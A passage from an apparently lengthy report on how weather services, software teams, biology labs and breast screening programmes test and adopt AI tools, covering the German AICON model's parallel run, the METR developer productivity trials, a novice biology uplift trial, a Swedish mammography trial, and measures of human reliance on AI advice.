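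The full change came a year later. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-11* (2026), issued on 29 January, told users that three intensity groups would replace the single label for significant severe weather. The new outlooks appeared on 3 March (Fox Weather, *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season*, 2026). The Storm Prediction Center had planned to move the launch to another day that week if there was a substantial threat of severe weather. According to a presentation by the centre's Evan Bentley, it also left the risk categories and their frequency unchanged, so users had only one new idea to learn.

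The long internal trial made sense because violent storms are rare, and forecasters could gain experience with them before anyone outside the centre relied on the forecasts. The National Weather Service says forecasters showed skill in distinguishing different intensities, but its announcement gives no scores.

Internal use could not show how the public and emergency managers would read the maps. Someone might mistake a high intensity for a high probability. People who received forecasts in the 2016 hazard information experiment were often confused when a low probability came with high confidence, which gives some reason to expect this mistake. User testing before the launch could have revealed such misunderstandings, but only public use shows how people act on the maps when real storms threaten.

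### AICON's parallel run

Germany's weather service introduced its AI model, AICON, through a parallel run, in which a new tool works alongside the existing one in live service before anyone depends on it. *AICON* reports that the model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025 and entered full operational use on 2 March 2026.

During those six months, the service could test the model's forecasts and everything around the model. It needed backup systems, links to forecasters' displays and instructions that operators could follow at any hour. It also packaged the model and its supporting software in a "container" so that the same version would run on development, test and operational computers. The service gave up exact reproducibility because it would have required too much computing, so two AICON runs from the same data can differ slightly.

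The parallel run covered autumn and winter, so forecasters had not used AICON through a summer thunderstorm season before its launch. The developers partly filled this gap by rerunning it for March to September 2025, which gave them a full year of forecasts to score. AICON's near-ground forecasts for the first few days were often better than those of ICON, the service's physics model, especially in summer. Its surface pressure forecasts were worse than ICON's from about the third day.

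Forecasters and developers found different faults in AICON. Forecasters noticed that it sometimes exaggerated the influence of mountains, which an average score could easily hide. Developers saw in rainfall maps that it also predicted unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coasts. The forecasters were unlikely to find this second fault because it becomes visible about 72 hours into a forecast, and they mainly looked at the first three days.

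In April 2026, when AICON was in routine use, Typhoon Sinlaku reached the highest hurricane category in the western Pacific. AICON predicted the storm's path better than ICON while the storm was still fairly weak, but did worse once it intensified rapidly. AICON also underestimated the storm's strength by more than ICON did. An evaluation focused on Germany and central Europe could have gone on for years without testing how AICON handles such a storm.

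### What slows adoption

The Storm Prediction Center has adopted several machine-learning tools to help predict and detect tornadoes, hail, severe wind and wildfires. In *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*, Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026) say that challenges in developing and introducing these tools may have slowed their adoption by forecasters, and that the centre has practices that help streamline the process. They do not specify the challenges or the practices in the published abstract.

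Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) give more specific findings in an earlier study with the same three people among its authors, *An assessment of how domain experts evaluate Machine Learning in operational meteorology*. They surveyed participants in the 2021 spring experiment, who judged machine learning in much the same way as other guidance. Researchers had suspected that forecasters were reluctant to use it because they couldn't see how it reached its results. But forecasters, researchers and academics differed notably over what makes a new product succeed in operations, so developers who never ask forecasters may work on the wrong features. The study recommends closer collaboration, thorough training and products whose behaviour developers can explain.

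Interviews between 2021 and 2023 also suggest that the AI label is not the main barrier. The 29 National Weather Service forecasters interviewed were tentatively open to AI, and the label made some of them more excited about a product, but they worried that AI might replace forecasters or remove them from the process. Forecasters may behave differently on shift than they report in surveys and interviews, so records of which tools they open would be useful additional evidence.

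NOAA lists some barriers that have little to do with forecasters' attitudes: a gap in staff knowledge of machine learning, isolated projects that don't share work, and the lack of a sustained path from early exploration to routine use. Shared software and longer-term funding could help with the last two, but closing the knowledge gap requires training, and a service has to cover forecasters' shifts while they learn.

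The WoFS trial suggests that it helps to consult forecasters before a trial. Researchers visited the flash-flood desk beforehand, watched forecasters work and added rainfall products in response to their feedback. This probably made WoFS easier to use, but it also means the results came from a group that had helped shape the tool.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

A weather service has to keep testing a tool after adopting it. Production monitoring can show that a forecast is late or missing, but an on-time forecast can still be wrong, so the service also needs to score the tool regularly, including on rare events. To find out whether forecasters improve on the tool, the service must score their forecasts on the same cases, as the National Hurricane Center does.

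Even these records won't show uplift once everyone uses the tool, so the best time to measure how well forecasters do without it is before adoption. Afterwards, a service could still run occasional replay exercises without the tool, which would also help forecasters stay prepared for an outage.

NOAA's policy and handbook explain how to stop a project on its way to routine use, but they give no procedure for withdrawing a tool that has reached level 9. A service could agree on one in advance. For example, it might suspend a new model that does clearly worse than the old one on the same days or repeatedly misses a dangerous kind of storm.

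A weather service can withdraw a new model more easily if the old one is still running. AICON takes its starting data from ICON's analysis, and ICON still produces its own forecasts, so German forecasters have an alternative. But the German service also distributes AICON's output to outside users, who would need notice and a replacement if it were withdrawn. If a service shuts down its old model to save money, it will find the new one much harder to suspend.

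### When the model changes

Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that moving a weather model from research to operations typically takes about a year. They expect AI coding tools and modern software methods to make updates more continuous. NOAA's HRRR-Cast, an AI emulator of its main short-range storm model, is already changing quickly. Its developers built it and moved it to a real-time demonstration within months in 2025. By March 2026 they had a new version with 3 km resolution, so a forecaster's opinion of the first version may no longer apply.

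Weather services can run a new version of a forecasting model on past weather and compare its forecasts with the old version's and with what happened, as the AICON developers did for the months before it went live. The test should leave out any period that the developers used to train or adjust the model, and use only data that would have arrived in time for each forecast.

A rerun measures only the model's performance. It can't show how forecasters would have used the new output, and a more accurate model may even lead to worse decisions. Suppose the old version is right on 80 days out of 100. Of its 20 errors, 15 involve storms near mountains, and forecasters have learned to correct all of these, so the forecasters and the model together are right on 95 days. The new version is right on 90 days, but its ten errors follow no pattern and forecasters correct none of them. The combined forecasts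 are now right on only 90 days, and will be right on even fewer if forecasters keep "correcting" storms near mountains out of habit.

The problem is greater for general AI models, such as those behind chatbots, because their developers may replace them within months. The WoFS trial at the flash-flood desk ended in 2020, and the paper about it came out in 2023. After the same delay, a paper about a trial of a general AI model could easily describe a version that nobody uses anymore. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the customer may also be unable to keep the old version for comparison.

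That doesn't make the old trial worthless, since some findings depend on the model much more than others:

| Earlier finding | After a new version |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | Test again on past cases |
| Probability at which to issue a warning | Test again, because the same percentage may now mean a different risk |
| Uplift and complementarity | Test again with people, especially if the pattern of errors has changed |
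| Workload | May carry over if the speed, display and amount of output are similar |
| Performance of people without the AI | May carry over if their training and other tools are similar |
| Problems with late data or crowded screens | Likely to carry over unless the developers have fixed them |

Changing the display can matter as much as changing the model. In the hazard information experiments, forecasters kept far more automated outlines in 2016 than in 2015, and changes to their software were probably the main reason.

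A service does not have to repeat a full trial for every update. It could keep a fixed set of replayed events, hidden from the developers, and score each new version on them. If the errors are similar in kind and number to the previous version's, a short check with a few forecasters may be enough. If the new version fails in different situations, the service should again compare forecasters' performance with and without the tool, using forecasters who have had time to learn the new version's faults.

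## Randomised trials of AI assistance: software, biology and breast screening

NOAA can put a tool into routine use without comparing forecasters who have it with forecasters who don't. Researchers in software, biology and medicine have made similar comparisons with randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI or which tasks they may use it for. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the AI. But randomisation does not make the people, tasks or scores resemble those in the real job, and three recent trials differ greatly in how closely theirs do.

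| | Software | Biology | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 16 experienced developers | 153 novices | About 106,000 women, and the radiologists who read their scans |
| Tasks | 246 tasks from the developers' own projects | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Routine mammograms |
| What chance decided | Whether the developer could use AI on a task | Each person's group | Each woman's group |
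| Comparison | No AI | Internet without AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| Main score | Time to finish | Share of people who completed three core tasks | Cancers diagnosed between screenings |

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the software trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI tools on programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

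Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers who could use it mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Setting the task list beforehand was important because earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without more work getting done.

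The researchers measured the change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it because, judging by the developers' own predictions, the AI condition had slightly harder tasks by chance. The adjustment is sensible because the developers made their predictions before the tasks were randomly assigned, but its size shows that chance can still affect the result considerably with 246 tasks.

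Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the AI's unreliability. The trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so the five are best treated as plausible guesses.

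AI might also have affected the quality of the code. The trial partly allowed for this, because other contributors usually reviewed the work and the recorded time included any corrections they asked for.

Earlier trials with set exercises had found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, a task unlike most programming work and similar to many examples that would have been in an AI's training data. The realism of the tasks may explain much of the difference, although the people and tools also differed.

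It is very uncertain how far the slowdown applied to other developers at the time. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates a 66–79% chance that early-2025 AI slowed developers down on average across settings. Under one set of assumptions, the average effect could be anything from 55% less time to 193% more. Most of this range's width comes from assumptions about how much results vary between trials. These assumptions are needed because a single trial can't show that variation, and some are borrowed from medicine and economics.

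### Felt and measured benefit

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with the 34 economists forecasting 39% and the 54 machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, both with and without AI. Estimating the effect of AI is harder because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. A forecaster who says that a new product sped up a warning faces the same difficulty.

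Self-reported gains have grown since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the median answer was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

AI can increase speed more than value because it changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold speed-up. Without AI, the researcher would not have built the chart, because it was worth only about two hours of work. The value gained per hour has therefore only doubled. In separate work, METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and uplift in value.

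There are reasons to doubt even the answers about value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. The researchers could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email responded, so the sample may contain too many enthusiasts. But the tools had improved a great deal in a year, so the 2025 error can't simply be subtracted from the 2026 answers.

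People who correctly judge their own speed may still misjudge how it affects their employer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With AI agents, code review took longer and more changes needed revision. The study was not randomised, so firms that adopted early may differ from the rest in other ways. However, it covers the work done after one person finishes a task, which METR's trial covered only in part.

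### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

These figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Among those who joined, 30–50% said in surveys that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

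Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to nine hours and the other four to four hours. This reduces the total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If the developer holds back the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. That figure is correct for the tasks in the trial, because the coin flips were still fair, but it underestimates how much time AI saves the developer across all ten tasks.

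Dropping a task after it has been randomly assigned is a bigger problem, because it makes the two conditions unequal. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks that remain will make working without AI look faster than it is.

Developers also struggled to record their time when they used AI agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran.

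The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One of its participants says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. AI could therefore have been more useful to these developers than the trial suggested, but these omissions don't explain why it slowed them down on the tasks they did submit.

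An outside analyst, TFD (2026), tried to estimate the bias in the follow-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped the missing half about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. TFD deliberately favoured high values, while METR thinks that the missing tasks and developers were a minority. Nobody can recover the true figure from the data, because the trial has no record of the tasks that developers held back.

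METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI and the same task of making a program run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back tasks, but the result measures the advantage of one model over another, not the uplift over working without AI.

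Weather testbeds have mostly avoided refusals because they test tools that forecasters don't yet depend on. A weather service that waited until after adoption to form a control group could face the same refusals as METR.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI companies and governments worry that language models could help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that have harmful as well as beneficial uses. The models do well on written biology tests, but good written answers may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested whether the models help such novices.

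The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, on computers that blocked language models. Four of these 76 later reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

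The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them, so the people scoring the work did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so that a group could not improve its success rate by losing its weakest members.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
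|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |

The main result is inconclusive, because the data are reasonably compatible with the models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to 2.6 times its level without them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

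The significant result in the last row is weaker than it looks. It includes only people who kept attending, and access to a language model may have affected who dropped out. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which allows for harm as well, would roughly double the p-value. Cell culture was also one of several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show a difference by chance.

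Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. People with access to language models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones, so these results are not independent evidence. The researchers also chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished. A modest benefit is still the most likely explanation of the results overall.

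Between the second and eighth weeks of this trial, people with language models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People without an AI system may therefore overestimate it too, which matters if a service decides what to buy by asking staff what they want.

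Computer-based tests give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. A novice can often submit the model's answer directly in a computer-based test, whereas laboratory work requires them to understand the advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out by hand.

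### What the biology trial can show about misuse

The trial used proxy tasks, which stand in for skills a person might need to cause harm. In some ways, success was easier than it would be in reality. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock, some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one complete project. The models had their safety filters switched off, so they may have given more information than the public versions would.

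In other ways the trial made success harder. Participants could work only during the sessions and could not ask another person for help. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. Someone determined to cause harm might have more time, motivation and technical skill than a paid student. Models have also improved a lot since 2025.

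The average effect is also the wrong quantity for judging the worst cases. The danger comes from the few people who would both want to cause harm and be capable of it, and a trial in which only nine people completed the core tasks provides almost no evidence about them. Even a precise ratio might not apply to other tasks. A model that makes success 1.4 times as likely on a task most students can do might make no difference to a much harder project, or it might remove the one obstacle that would have stopped someone.

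Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The trial is good evidence that written test scores can exaggerate how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory. The lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the models were safe.

### Breast screening in routine service

The breast screening trial took place within Sweden's normal screening programme. Sweden invites eligible women every 18 months to two years, or every year if they have a higher risk, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.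 The software also helped radiologists detect possible cancers.

The AI therefore both divided up the work and gave advice, and the trial can't separate the two effects. The trial compared a screening service that used AI with one that did not, which is the comparison a health service needs when deciding whether to switch. It did not compare the same radiologist with and without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The final analysis included 53,043 women in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the standard group. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next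 screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see at screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method was no worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result narrowly met the margin. This does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the main result depended on fewer than 200 cancers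 among 106,000 participants.

The case for AI is stronger when radiologists' workload is also considered. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A health service might accept a small risk of more missed cancers in return for a reduction that large, especially if it is short of radiologists.

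Sensitivity, the medical name for probability of detection (POD), is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval afterwards. For the AI group, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. The increase from 73.8% was statistically significant (p = 0.031). However, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still have saved lives, but some may have been harmless cancers that would never have needed treatment, which would raise sensitivity without helping anyone.

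The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more worrying than those still confined to where they began, so this is some evidence against overdiagnosis. The evidence would be more convincing if later screening rounds found fewer advanced cancers in the AI group.

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared. It was equally high in both groups, but even a high specificity can leave many false alarms when almost all the women are healthy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives figures from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group for further tests, and found cancer in 0.61% and 0.51% of all women in the respective groups.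 Nearly three quarters of the recalls in each group were therefore false alarms, a share that weather services call the false alarm ratio.

The trial ran inside the normal screening service, so the radiologists were doing their real job, with real patients and the usual demands on their attention. However, the trial randomised the women but not the radiologists. The very large number of women makes the result precise for the radiologists who took part, but gives little idea of how much it would vary with other teams.

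The software also had time to change during the two-year wait for interval cancers. The trial used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions* found that, on past mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the software had rated many mammograms as high-risk where screening had missed the cancer. Recalling every woman with a top score would not necessarily be better, because many healthy women get one too.

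### Uplift without complementarity

None of the three trials scored the AI alone on the same tasks as the people, so they can't measure complementarity. The 2024 review *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

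In the review's example, one group of researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. Uplift and complementarity are in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

People improved on the AI's answers for birds but made them worse for hotel reviews. The rest of the data followed a similar pattern. The combination beat both people and AI by an average of 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The reviewers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but tasks that suit people may differ in other ways from tasks that suit AI.

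The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 standard deviations better, although this gain was not significantly different from zero. Deciding whether to issue a warning is a choice between fixed options, while writing the explanation that emergency managers valued highly is closer to creating something.

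Part of the average shortfall may come from luck, which inflates the better of two measured scores just as it inflates the best score among several hurricane models. If people alone, AI alone and the combination were all equally good, and luck moved each measured score by a standard deviation of 4 points, the combination would seem to fall short by about 2.3 points on average. This effect is largest when people and AI are about equally good, so it is much less likely to explain the losses where the AI was far ahead.

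In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor dividing the work between person and AI made a significant difference. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, both were associated with greater uplift, and dividing the work was also associated with better complementarity. The update's findings are exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The breast screening trial divided the work in a similar way, using software to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

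A more basic criticism is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most of the studies did not tell participants whether their decisions had been right. Complementarity was somewhat higher in the studies that gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with positive complementarity when participants also got feedback, and with negative complementarity when they did not. The studies differed in other ways, so these results do not prove that feedback was the cause.

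The criticism is important for weather services because forecasters usually learn within hours or days whether they were right, so the average loss of 0.23 may be too pessimistic for them. But feedback does not guarantee better results than the AI alone. Hurricane forecasters see the outcome of every forecast, and their 2025 track forecasts were still mostly less accurate than those of Google DeepMind's model. It was their first season with the model, so they had little time to learn when to follow it.

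Professional expertise doesn't guarantee complementarity either. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analysed seven medical studies and found that people working with AI did better than both unaided people and the AI alone in only three. In the other four, the AI alone did better than unaided people, and people working with it didn't correct its mistakes well enough to improve on its results.

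### How the weather trials compare

The weather experiments and these trials have different strengths:

| Trial | What chance assigned | Working professionals | Real work | When the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar replays, 2015 | Groups of forecasters to radar speeds | Yes | No | Before the test |
| Storm outlooks, 2022 | People | Some | Live weather, but no public forecasts | By the next day |
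| Software, 2025 | Tasks | Yes | Yes | When the developer finishes |
| Biology, 2025 | People | No | No | When staff test the sample |
| Breast screening, 2021–2022 | Women | Yes | Yes | Up to two years later |

Randomisation is most useful where people would otherwise choose when to use the AI. For example, forecasters on shift might open a new product mainly on difficult days, so its use would be associated with poor forecasts even if it helped.

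But random assignment does not increase the number of independent cases. One woman's cancer is almost unrelated to another's, so 106,000 women provide a great deal of independent evidence. In the 2022 outlook experiment, randomly assigning more people to each group would have reduced the effect of individual skill, but it would not have added any independent weather cases.

Working professionals' knowledge can greatly change a trial's result. METR's developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, while a newcomer to the same code might have gained a lot. The biology trial used novices because its question was about them, so its result doesn't apply to trained biologists. A weather service that tested a tool on students could adopt something that helps beginners but slows down its own staff.

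The biggest advantage of weather as a testing ground is that the outcome arrives quickly and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecast. METR could time its developers but had no equally clear way to score their decisions about the code. Gommers and colleagues had to wait two years to count missed cancers. In a weather testbed, researchers can usually compare a warning with storm reports the next day, although the reports are incomplete. They can therefore score the decision as well as its speed, and repeat the test before the tool is updated.

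## Measuring whether people rely on AI advice when they should

A trial can show no uplift for two opposite reasons. People may ignore the AI even when it is right, or they may follow it so readily that its mistakes cancel out its help. Encouraging people to use the AI more would help in the first case but do harm in the second. Uplift alone doesn't show which is happening, so a trial also has to measure how people respond to individual pieces of advice.

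Researchers can ask people whether they trust the AI, record whether they look at its advice, check whether their decisions follow it, or check whether they follow it only when it is right. Only some of these methods measure trust, which is an attitude, roughly the belief that the AI will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, the degree to which a decision follows the advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Conversely, a forecaster may trust a model in general but reject today's prediction.

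### What forecasters say they trust

In *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about experimental AI guidance. Nine saw a product that predicted whether storms would rotate, form a line or be disorganised, and seven saw one that predicted large hail. After reading one background slide, they rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then thought aloud as they read about six of its features, such as its training data, past accuracy and developers, and rated it again.

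The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Information about past accuracy made the product seem more trustworthy to 14 of the 16 forecasters, and information about the developers did so for 11.

These higher ratings did not mean the forecasters were ready to use the product. One raised a rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted "my own personal experience" with it before trusting it further, and another wanted to see more events, with real radar data. Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters come to trust guidance gradually, by reading about it, exploring it outside their shifts and then watching how it performs in real weather. A forecaster's rating at the end of a one-week testbed visit may therefore poorly predict how that forecaster will use the product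 a year later.

The rise in ratings is also hard to interpret because no comparison group rated the product twice without the extra information. The researchers chose what the forecasters read, and some forecasters may have felt they ought to react to it. Even a real rise in trust is good only if the product is trustworthy, and the interviews included no forecasting task that could test this.

*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* reports that participants in the 2021 survey at the spring experiment judged machine-learning products much as they judged other guidance. This doesn't show that forecasters use both equally, because a forecaster could think equally well of two models and open only the familiar one.

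People's stated reliance on an AI system predicts their behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between stated reliance and the tendency to follow the system's recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425² ≈ 0.18). Questionnaires may help explain why people behave as they do, but they are a weak substitute for observing that behaviour.

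### Which products forecasters open

Evaluators can use software to record what people look at instead of asking them. In the 2019 spring experiment, ten forecasters drew outlooks with the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS) in evening sessions of about four hours. Wilson, Gallo and colleagues gave each forecaster a separate web viewer and logged every product the forecaster opened (*Analysis of End User Access of Warn-on-Forecast Guidance Products*, 2021). Two forecasters worked on each of 13 days, which gave 26 cases.

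The forecasters opened 131 different products at least once, but they opened more than half of these in fewer than four cases. In an average case, a forecaster opened 29 different products a total of 76 times. Maps of predicted radar echoes and of rotation each accounted for about 30% of the openings, and maps of hail and of surface wind for about 10% each.

Wilson and colleagues also compared the order in which forecasters opened products. They turned each session into a string of letters, with one letter for each category of product, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For two strings of equal length:

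similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of string)

If one forecaster opens radar, rotation and hail maps and another opens radar, rotation and wind maps, their sequences differ by one edit out of three, so the similarity is 0.67. The median across all pairs of cases was only 0.33. Even forecasters who opened nearly the same mix of products on the same day could open them in quite different orders.

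Viewing habits had little clear connection with the quality of the outlooks. Two forecasters working on the same day tended to have better scores when their viewing patterns were more alike, but easy weather could explain both, since an obvious tornado threat leads everyone to the same maps and is also easier to forecast. Wilson and colleagues calculated 91 correlations and found eight that were both significant and at least moderate in strength. Chance alone would make about 4.6 of the 91 significant (91 × 0.05), so the individual results call for caution.

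Logging how often forecasters open each product is a limited way to measure reliance. The most important limit is that a forecaster may open a map and reject what it shows. A forecaster can also leave a map on the screen while studying radar elsewhere, so Wilson and colleagues did not use the logs to measure how long anyone looked at a product. The counts also depend on the website's design. Forecasters had to click back and forth through the 18 individual WoFS forecasts, so the researchers merged these into one product to keep them from dominating the totals.

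Logs are much better at detecting products that nobody uses. If forecasters never open a product, an improvement in their forecasts probably has some other cause. In the 2022 experiment with machine-learning guidance, logs could also have shown whether the control group stayed off the new pages.

### How far people follow advice

The share of final decisions that agree with the AI is the simplest measure of reliance, but a poor one, because two competent forecasters will agree on most days without influencing each other. Researchers can separate influence from coincidence by asking a person for an answer before showing them the advice, then letting them revise it.

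If the answer is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

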